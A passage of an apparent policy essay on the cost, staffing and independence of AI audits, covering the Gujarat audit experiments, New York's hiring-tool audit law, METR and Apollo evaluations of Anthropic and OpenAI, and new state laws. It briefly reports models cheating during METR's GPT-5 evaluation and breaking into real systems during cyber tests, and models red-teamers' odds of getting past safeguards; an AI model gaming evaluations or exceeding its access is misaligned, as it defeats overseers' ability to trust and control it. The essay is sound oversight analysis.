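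False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, from 29 percent of readings to about 5 percent. Some firms audited plants in both halves of the experiment at once and reported more pollution where the new terms applied, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop. Under the new terms, auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

About six months after the last audits, the plants with reformed audits were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, than the other plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate that figure, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity,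 for the worst violators, so they had the most to fear from an honest report. Better audits would probably have achieved little if the regulator had never punished anyone.

The experiment doesn't show whether higher fees alone make audits honest, because the researchers introduced all the changes together and couldn't measure the effect of each one. Their cost estimates suggest that the higher fee wasn't enough by itself. Taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making the numbers up, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Honest auditors under the new terms earned slightly less per plant than dishonest ones had earned under the old terms. The higher fee made honest work possible, but auditors presumably did it because their work was re-checked and plants could no longer choose their auditor.

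Paying for accuracy probably helped too. The pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, even though the average fee hadn't changed. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers introduced the bonuses for everyone in the scheme at once.

If a re-check costs about as much as the original measurements, re-checking a fifth of them adds roughly 8,000 rupees per plant. That brings the total cost under the reform to about 53,000 rupees, a little more than twice the old price, but audits at the old price mostly reported made-up results.

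### Twice as many inspections

The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on inspections by the regulator's own staff. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that they doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and chose the timing and targets of the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more often.

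The regulator had already been targeting its visits well. It inspected half the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. The researchers estimate that a visit the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. In a 2014 version of the paper, they also estimate that the average inspection cost plants about half as much in the group with extra visits as in the comparison group, because random visits were less likely to reach the extreme polluters.

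An auditor's hours are therefore a poor measure of an audit's quality. If an AI auditor reads twice as many transcripts, choosing the extra ones at random, it may find hardly any more serious misconduct. Another auditor could skip half the transcripts and miss little if it knew which half to keep, but knowing that would be hard. Even after years of inspections, Gujarat's regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

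Random checks worked better on the auditors than on the plants, probably because the re-checks only had to make each auditor expect that someone might repeat a measurement. The extra plant inspections had to find a few extreme polluters among many ordinary plants, which random visits do badly.

### Why low fees can look harmless

Companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine high-risk industries and describes auditors chosen by the client as flexible and efficient, but with a reason to be lenient if they want to be rehired.

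It is hard to learn from ordinary financial audits whether low fees make this worse, because nobody assigns the fees at random. Suppose that skimping on an audit doubles the number of serious errors left in the accounts. With a full audit, 2 percent of simple companies and 10 percent of complicated ones have such an error. With a cheap audit, the figures are 4 and 20 percent. If simple companies make up 80 percent of the cheap audits and 20 percent of the full ones, the overall error rates are:

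cheap audits: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%

full audits: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

The cheap audits look better, even though they double the risk for every company. Researchers can adjust for a company's size and industry, but the auditor usually knows more about the client's problems than any database contains. An auditor may also charge a new client less but work the full hours, in which case the low fee does no harm. Researchers can count an error only after someone finds it, so an auditor who misses errors that nobody else finds will have a clean record. A study that finds little harm from low fees could be right, or any of these factors could explain its result.

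Comparing two judgments of the same company avoids part of the problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of credit ratings in which the rated company paid one agency and investors paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by the company had more business at stake. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Both results fit the Gujarat experiment, but they concern conflicts of interest and supervision and don't show what happens when an honest auditor gets fewer hours.

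Small cuts may really do little harm, because the first hours of a search tend to find the most. If a red-teamer needs m hours on average to get past a model's safeguards, and each hour has the same chance of success, the chance of succeeding within h hours is:

1 − e^(−h/m)

| Hours of red-teaming | Cost at $175 an hour | Chance of success if m = 100 | Chance of success if m = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
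| 400 | $70,000 | 98% | 63% |
| 200 | $35,000 | 86% | 39% |
| 100 | $17,500 | 63% | 22% |
| 50 | $8,750 | 39% | 12% |

Cutting the work from 400 hours to 200 lowers the chance of success by 12 percentage points on the easier model and by 24 on the harder one. An audit firm could therefore halve its hours one year, see little change in what it finds, and keep the lower budget as safeguards improve. By the time the cut seriously weakens its audits, clients will think of the lower price as normal.

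### 391 employers and 18 published audits

New York City has the longest experience with mandatory audits of AI. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

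The required impact ratio is simple to calculate. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and keep using the tool.

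Late in 2023, 155 students looked for these audits on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and the researchers who organized them found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices employers must give job seekers. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) stress that the other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some don't use such tools. Others have decided that the law doesn't cover their tool. They can do this fairly easily, because the law applies only if the tool's output counts for more than any other factor or overrules a human decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

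Many employers also had good financial reasons to avoid publishing. The fine is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year for one violation. The hypothetical hiring tool in an earlier section cost $44,000 a year to audit, so on fines alone, skipping that audit would save money if the chance of a full year's maximum fine were below 8 percent. The real threshold is lower because the city's law requires a much less extensive audit. Employers also worry about lawsuits. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, so a cheaper audit wouldn't have changed those clients' minds.

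The state comptroller later reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to the comptroller's press release, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Enforcement relies on complaints, and applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. The agency has since agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises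 Improvements*.

### Legal audits that reveal very little

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but not necessarily more informative ones. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Many followed the rules but still couldn't show whether an employer's tool was biased.

Missing data is the most common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and several audits lacked this information for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could matter. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

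s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

In the example above, suppose that 30 more applicants didn't state their sex. If all 30 were women the tool rejected, its selection rate for women would be 40/130, or 31 percent, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.62. If all 30 were women it selected, the ratio would rise to 1.08. The researchers admit that such extreme cases are unlikely. On the same extreme assumption, 70 percent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, 28 percent could still have been below 0.8.

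Sixteen percent of the audit reports relied on test data instead of real applicants, which the rules allow when an employer has too little data of its own. In at least one, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores average about the same for every group, so any tool would pass such an audit, even one that rejected every woman. Other auditors pooled data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer that published the audit.

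Auditors can also choose data that makes a tool look good. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people involved in these audits. One auditor said the city's guidance has almost nothing about how to sample data, and that a dishonest auditor could very easily pick the records that gave the best results. Others struggled to get any data, because the law binds employers and not the vendors that build the tools. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female.

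Published results probably make the tools look better than they are. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. In the later and larger collection, 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, which is compatible with the first figure because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. Readers can't correct for audits that employers paid for but never posted.

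The Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the law was too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The law is poor evidence of how low fees affect audits, because weak data, loose definitions and rare enforcement would have hurt expensive audits too. But it does show that a market can end up with audits that satisfy the law and give applicants almost no information.

### A fast search that missed an incident

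In July 2026, Anthropic wanted to find out quickly whether its models had broken into real computer systems during cyber security tests. AI agents helped it search about 141,000 transcripts, and it reported three incidents on July 30. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. The company noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and the missing set contained a fourth incident, from January.

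Anthropic then greatly widened its search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The rushed search left out a set of transcripts, and readers of the July announcement could not have known this. Anthropic was still probably right to publish early, because the public learned of three incidents about six weeks before the full account appeared in September, and the later search corrected the record. A quick report does much more damage when nobody plans to finish the work.

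Time for tests before a release is limited, because the company may launch the product as soon as that time is up. The hypothetical $450,000 audit needs 1,600 hours, or five people for eight weeks. If the company allows only three weeks, the same five people have 600 hours. The example sets aside that many for documents, interviews, planning and the report, so none would be left for testing. The auditor could bring in 13 or 14 people instead, if it could find them, but extra people wouldn't shorten some delays, such as waiting for the company to answer questions or fix a broken API.

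Auditors can save time by asking the company for information they would otherwise have to establish through tests. For its evaluation of GPT-5 before release, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning, which caught many cases of cheating. A checklist is a sensible use of limited time, and a company that lies on one takes a real risk if the truth comes out. But a checklist won't catch an honest company's mistakes about its own model.

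### Two reviews of one risk report

METR has reviewed different parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's own report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only a company's report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its evidence and whether the company has overlooked an obvious risk, but they can't establish whether the evidence is accurate or whether the company left out results that would have weakened its case.

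METR reviewed another section of the report, on the risks of AI that automates research, with access to a private version and extensive other non-public data from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

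The two reviews cover different subjects, so this isn't a controlled comparison, and METR might have raised the same doubt after reading the report alone. But it does suggest that access to the underlying data helps an auditor judge how close a company is to danger, which the auditor may dispute even when it accepts the main conclusion. METR had a similar experience when it examined four companies in early 2026. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

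Readers don't always benefit when an auditor gets better access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, particularly in a report about speeding up AI research. METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust. Anthropic removed nothing from the lightweight review, but METR had seen much less material that was sensitive.

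### Cuts that readers can't see

A reader of an audit report has a fair chance of noticing some losses of quality and almost no chance of noticing others.

| What the auditor cuts or gives up | Effect on the result | What a reader can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Some risks go unexamined | Usually visible if the report lists what the auditor covered, but accidental gaps are invisible |
| Effort to bring out the model's abilities | The model looks weaker than it is | Visible only if the report gives the tools, token limits and hours, and the reader is an expert |
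| Repeated runs | Rare failures go unnoticed | Easy to detect if the report gives the number of runs |
| Checking the company's statements | The company's mistakes and omissions end up in the audit | Visible only if the auditor says which statements it checked |
| Control over the data | The result may describe flattering cases or another company's users | Rarely visible |
| Speed of publication | People make decisions before they see the finding | Visible afterward, from the dates |
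| Blunt wording | Readers underestimate the problem | Almost never visible, unless the auditor can disclose what the company changed |

Running a test fewer times saves little money and makes the result much less precise. At $2 a run, cutting 3,000 runs to 300 saves $5,400. If neither test finds a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Both reports can say that no failures were found, but anyone who sees the number of runs can work out the difference.

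Skipping the work of bringing out a model's abilities saves more and is harder to notice. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks on such work, priced earlier at about $28,000, and raised a leading model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. An auditor who skipped it would report a lower score from the same tasks and number of runs. The company would probably be pleased with the lower score, and an auditor who did the work properly would look expensive and unusually pessimistic.

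Auditors can soften their wording at no cost, and readers may be unable to tell. Readers of the OpenAI inquiry know that worry about future access affected some judgment calls only because the researchers said so. For the lightweight review, Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and that they made only minor changes after its feedback and kept all their conclusions. Auditors can disclose this in a few sentences, so that readers know who had the final say.

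Disclosure can't show whether the auditor did the testing well. In Gujarat, the regulator already distrusted the audits, but only a second measurement showed which readings were false. The testing in the hypothetical $450,000 audit costs $235,000, which covers 1,000 hours of labor and $60,000 in tokens. Paying a second team to repeat a random fifth of it would cost about $47,000, or 10 percent of the price of the audit. The company would also have to spend time and effort giving another outside team access.

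## How many auditors there are and who pays them

A second team can repeat a fifth of the tests only if there are enough qualified people to form one. Few people can test a frontier model well, and many of them work for the companies that build the models.

METR is the outside auditor whose staff is easiest to count. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) puts the number at about 35, and METR's website lists 25 technical staff. METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) asked donors for around $5 million for each of three lines of work in 2026, or around $15 million in total. On August 14, 2026, METR announced commitments of about $71 million, nearly five times that total, raised within six months. At $315,000 per person per year, the rate in the worked example, 35 people cost $11 million a year. The commitments would therefore pay the current staff for more than six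 years, or about 75 people for three, provided that AI companies keep giving METR free tokens.

To grow to 75 people, METR would have to hire 40 more, and if they came from other auditing organizations, the total number of auditors wouldn't change. The table gives a rough estimate of that number in late 2026.

| Organization | People able to audit a frontier model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 25 | Its list of technical staff |
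| Apollo Research | 20 | Assumption |
| UK AI Security Institute | 60 | Assumption |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government | 15 | Assumption |
| EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission | 15 | Assumption |
| SecureBio, Transluce, Goodfire and others | 25 | Assumption |
| Total | 160 | |

The assumed numbers include only people who could do a substantial part of an audit, not managers, policy staff or researchers who work on other questions. The total falls to about 93 if the assumed numbers are all double the true ones, and rises to 295 if they are all half the true ones. At $315,000 each, 160 people cost about $50 million a year.

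### From people to audits

The number of audits these people can do in a year is:

people × working months × share of time spent on audits / person-months per audit

Auditors also write new tests, do research and advise governments. If auditors work 11 months a year and spend 40 percent of that time on audits, METR can supply 110 person-months a year and the whole group can supply about 700. The last column of the next table assumes that ten developers each make five major releases a year and that every release needs an audit.

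| Type of audit | Person-months each | Audits a year, METR | Audits a year, all 160 people | Person-months for 50 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a company's monitoring (two people, three weeks) | 1.5 | 73 | 467 | 75 |
| Hypothetical $450,000 audit (1,600 hours) | 10 | 11 | 70 | 500 |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI (six people, four months) | 24 | 4 | 29 | 1,200 |

The first and last rows describe real projects. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks. Mowshowitz reports the size of Apollo's team.

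METR's record suggests that 11 full audits a year is too optimistic. It published 11 assessments of AI companies between March and early November 2026, but several were much smaller than the hypothetical audit. One took one person three weeks, and the OpenAI inquiry took at most about three person-months. Seven of the 11 concerned Anthropic alone and three OpenAI alone. Only the four-company exercise covered Google or Meta. Auditors work with the companies that let them in, so having more auditors wouldn't necessarily mean that more companies get audited.

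### If every release needs an audit

On these assumptions, the field could just about audit every major release at the $450,000 level, using 500 of its 700 person-months. It has far too few person-months to give every release an assessment like Apollo's.

Even the cheaper option would cause delays, because releases don't arrive evenly. The field could start just under six audits a month. If 50 releases fall at random through the year, the average is 4.2 a month, but six or more arrive in about 24 percent of months. In those months, either some releases would wait or some auditors would do less. Developers probably time their releases in response to one another, which would make the busy months busier.

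The calculation treats all auditors as interchangeable, but they have different specialties. If an audit needs aᵢ person-months from each kind of specialist i and the field can supply Aᵢ a year, the number of audits it can do in a year is the smallest of the ratios Aᵢ/aᵢ. Suppose only 12 of the 160 people know enough biology to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. They supply about 53 person-months a year, so if each audit needs two of those, the field can do 26 audits a year instead of 70. Biology reviews can also take a long time. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes SecureBio's pilot review of the chemical and biological section of an Anthropic risk report. Over two months, Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions and supplied 110 pages of extra material.

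A regulator could make better use of the same auditors by auditing companies instead of individual releases. Two assessments a year the size of Apollo's at each of ten companies would take 480 person-months, slightly less than a small audit of each of the 50 releases. The auditors would miss some changes between visits, but they could examine internal models, staff practices and security, which a release audit mostly leaves out.

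### The much larger assurance industry

Consulting and accounting firms have far more people. One example in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) is Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and omit, for example, how often a model writes insecure code.

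General audit firms know how to review documents, interview staff and check whether a company follows its own procedures. If they did all the document reviews and interviews in the hypothetical audit, and half of the planning, management and writing, specialists would need only 7.3 person-months per audit, and the field could do about 95 audits a year instead of 70. The evaluations and red-teaming would still need specialists. States that want to certify auditors should therefore probably certify them for particular kinds of work.

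Accenture intends to do the specialist work too. In September 2026 it agreed to embed evaluators at Anthropic, led by Faculty, its specialist AI business, to red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. Together that is at least $400 million a year, about eight times the estimated payroll of all 160 specialists and enough to pay about 1,270 people $315,000 each. Much of it will presumably go on computing, software and training, but even a quarter would pay for about twice as many people as the field has now.

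### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, desks and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows the material to outsiders and has them publish their conclusions and reasoning.

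Anthropic now sorts outside evaluators into three tiers.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic thinks a narrow investigation needs | Anthropic has to approve |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | No approval needed; Anthropic can have certain categories of information removed, and the evaluator can say whether the removal was justified |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee sees, including training and safeguards in operation | As in tier 2 |

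METR is the only evaluator in tier 3. 春夏冬 reports that METR's team still can't see customer data or legally privileged material, and normally can't see the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that an evaluator who also works with competitors could accidentally leak the architecture. For the same reason, the team can't share its work with the rest of METR, including colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

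That makes sense for security, but it leaves fewer people for other work. If all six are technical staff, METR has 19 other technical staff for everything else, including the two assessments that METR and OpenAI intend to carry out. METR can't send any of those 19 to help at Anthropic during a busy month, or easily move the six to other work.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings in this tier, but it makes the final decision on whether a passage belongs to a category it may remove (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). METR can then say publicly what access it had. Individual projects can have stricter terms. For the assessment of AI research at Anthropic that METR published on November 5, the company had the right to remove any non-public information.

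Apollo's terms at OpenAI are similar in some respects. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from an engineer's careless remark, but it also makes employees less useful as sources, particularly on subjects the company would rather not discuss.

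### Is METR too small and too close?

Gyges thinks METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because about 35 people, only some of whom evaluate models, can't follow what a company with thousands of employees is doing. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

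Critics also point to personal and financial ties. One of the lead investigators in the OpenAI inquiry is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that he joined after the investigation had ended. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, funded that program. Gyges suspects that RAND was always expected to pass the money to METR but admits having no proof.

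METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It also has a conflict of interest policy and says it discloses in its reports any conflicts it can't remove. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to judging what models can do. That is true and explains why the conflicts exist, but it doesn't remove them.

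METR's publications are better evidence. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. After reading the non-public version, it also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and it recommended publishing four of the removed pieces of information. METR wrote this while Anthropic could still have blocked publication, so its social ties evidently don't stop it from criticizing the company. They might still affect how hard it looks for problems or how it words a close judgment.

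Whether a team of six is too small depends on what people expect from it. At $315,000 a person, six people cost $1.9 million a year, less than the several million dollars that Brundage and colleagues estimate for high assurance (AAL-3). A team that size can investigate a few important questions deeply, but it can't certify that the whole company is safe. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors encourages the public to expect that certification. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources or companies give little weight to their findings.

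Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access, and more staff or greater courtesy would not change that. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could tell the public, which would embarrass the company, but only a law or a binding contract could preserve METR's access against Anthropic's wishes.

### Who could pay

| Source of money | Effect on independence | Effect on the amount of auditing |
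|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Weak, because the company can hire someone more lenient next time | Large and fast |
| Donors | Better, unless donors have a stake in an AI company | Depends on the interests of a few people and foundations |
| Donated API credits | The company can withdraw them | Makes very large inquiries possible but pays no salaries |
| Public budgets | Independent of the company, though not of politics | Steady until the next budget |
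| Insurers | They lose money if an audit is wrong, but only up to the policy's limit | Follows insurable losses |
| A levy on developers | Good if a separate body chooses the auditor and sets the fee | Can grow with the industry |

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. In the same announcement, the company says the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither arrangement exists yet. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore has two reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. An audit paid for by the audited company can still be much better than no audit, especially if the contract fixes the fee in advance and doesn't let the company cancel because of a finding.

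A conflict of interest can also arise without any fee. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an auditor's owners have far more at stake than the next contract if they might one day sell to the company they audit. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the work is closer to consulting than to a public audit.

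Auditors funded by donations don't depend on fees from the developers they audit, and METR's income shows that donations can pay for a good deal of work, but they don't cover the tokens. A rigorous two-month inquiry like the one at OpenAI would use more than $10 million in credits, so METR's $71 million would pay for at most seven, even if none of it went to salaries. Gyges counts free credits as income from the auditee, which seems right. A law could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring developers to give any qualified auditor a fixed amount of computing that they couldn't withdraw after an unwelcome report.

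METR already receives some public money. It lists the UK AI Security Institute among its funders and has a technical assistance contract with the EU AI Office. Governments can also employ auditors themselves and give them legal powers that donors can't. But a government that wants its own AI companies to beat foreign ones isn't neutral either, and public pay scales make it hard to compete with those companies for staff. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

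An insurer should be willing to pay for an audit if

reduction in the probability of a loss × insured loss > price of the audit

An insurer with a $100 million policy recovers the price of a $450,000 audit if the audit lowers the probability of a full loss by 0.45 percentage points. Insurers therefore have a financial reason to want accurate audits of ordinary products, such as the hospital and hiring tools. This incentive is too weak for catastrophes. If a model could cause $100 billion in damage and the policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer bears a thousandth of the loss and will pay for far too little auditing.

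A levy separates paying for an audit from choosing the auditor, as the Gujarat experiment did. Fifty audits at $450,000 each would cost $22.5 million a year, and staffing six-person teams embedded at ten companies would add $19 million. If developers had $100 billion in combined revenue, a levy of about 0.04 percent would cover both. Basing the levy on revenue would help small developers, since a flat fee of $450,000 would take 9 percent of the revenue of a company with $5 million a year.

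The levy would raise the money long before there were enough auditors for it to be spent well. The fifty audits and ten embedded teams need 1,160 person-months of work a year, and existing auditors can supply about 700. Closing the gap would take around 100 more auditors, each giving the same 40 percent of their time. Many of the people with the right experience work at the AI companies, so hiring them would bring in more of the social ties that Gyges objects to.

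## What current and proposed rules require, and who can afford them

The rules adopted so far require much less than a full audit of every major release. Three US states passed laws on outside audits of frontier developers in 2026, but only Illinois requires the audits. California will designate qualified auditors but won't require anyone to hire them, and Virginia is studying whether to license auditors. The White House has a voluntary accord with six companies. The European Union requires outside audits only for some high-risk systems.

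### Illinois requires audits, California designates auditors

Illinois's SB 315 covers developers of large models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they did. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, according to *SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis of a California bill on the same subject. The auditor must report on the developer's internal controls, any significant departure from the law, and its own methods and conflicts of interest. State officials can read the report, and the developer publishes a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, and the Transparency Coalition lists it among the laws enacted in 2026.

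The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, so a vague framework is easy to comply with. For example, a developer that promises only to "consider" outside red-teaming can comply without doing any. Most of the work would be reading records and interviewing staff, which general audit firms can do. *AI Audits*, a 2025 policy memo on earlier state bills, recommends an accounting firm as the lead auditor, with a specialist in frontier models working under it. If specialists spent 7.3 person-months on each audit, as calculated earlier for this division of work, ten developers would need about 73 person-months a year, roughly a tenth of what the field can supply.

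California's SB 813 changed almost completely before the governor signed it on September 9. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes the earlier versions. In 2025, the bill would have let private bodies certify AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. A later version would have created a state commission to write safety standards. The final law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organizations. No company has to hire one. These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result.

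A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry and bars unregistered people and firms from offering AI audits. Earlier versions of at least four other California bills required outside audits of frontier models, health care systems or companion chatbots. By July 2026, none had become law with that requirement.

California's official cost estimates cover only what the state would spend. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (January 2026) lists the Justice Department's costs as unknown and estimates a day in court at about $10,500. Part of the analysis concerns the advantage in lawsuits that lawmakers later dropped, so it is of limited use for estimating the final law's cost. A California Legislature analysis of the 2025 version of AB 1405 estimates that building and running the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If the registry handled only the 70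 frontier audits a year that specialists could do, it would cost $71,000 to $143,000 per audit, up to almost a third of the hypothetical $450,000 audit price. If it handled 5,000 audits a year, mostly of simpler products such as hiring tools, it would cost $1,000 to $2,000 per audit.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813 because California was setting up a system to approve auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit. It also objected to a clause that makes an audit relevant evidence in court, since companies might then buy audits to protect themselves. Companies might do so, and those purchases could be the law's main source of demand for audits. An auditor considering spending $600,000 on test suites and certification needs a reason to expect customers. Illinois's law creates customers but has no system for approving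 auditors, so the two states' laws would work better together.

### Six companies with a December 31 deadline

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the results. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

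The companies agreed on deadlines on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and that minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

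The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check exist, and some may end up helping to write them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that a firm that helped design a company's controls may not judge them objectively. Desai's own firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the concern is sound. The accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence means, so a company could keep its promise with a team of embedded evaluators or with one consultant on a short contract.

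Auditing all six companies at the AAL-1 price of $300,000 to $600,000 each would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside evaluators, so the accord may change little for them and more for the other four.

An executive order from June 2026 lets companies give the federal government access to new models for 30 days before release. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the same month, would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verification organization to audit them twice a year. The organization would also judge whether the developer's framework is adequate, which the Illinois auditors don't have to do. At $1 million an audit, ten developers would pay a total of $20 million a year. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed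 by then has to be reintroduced.

### Europe's mix of self-assessment and outside checks

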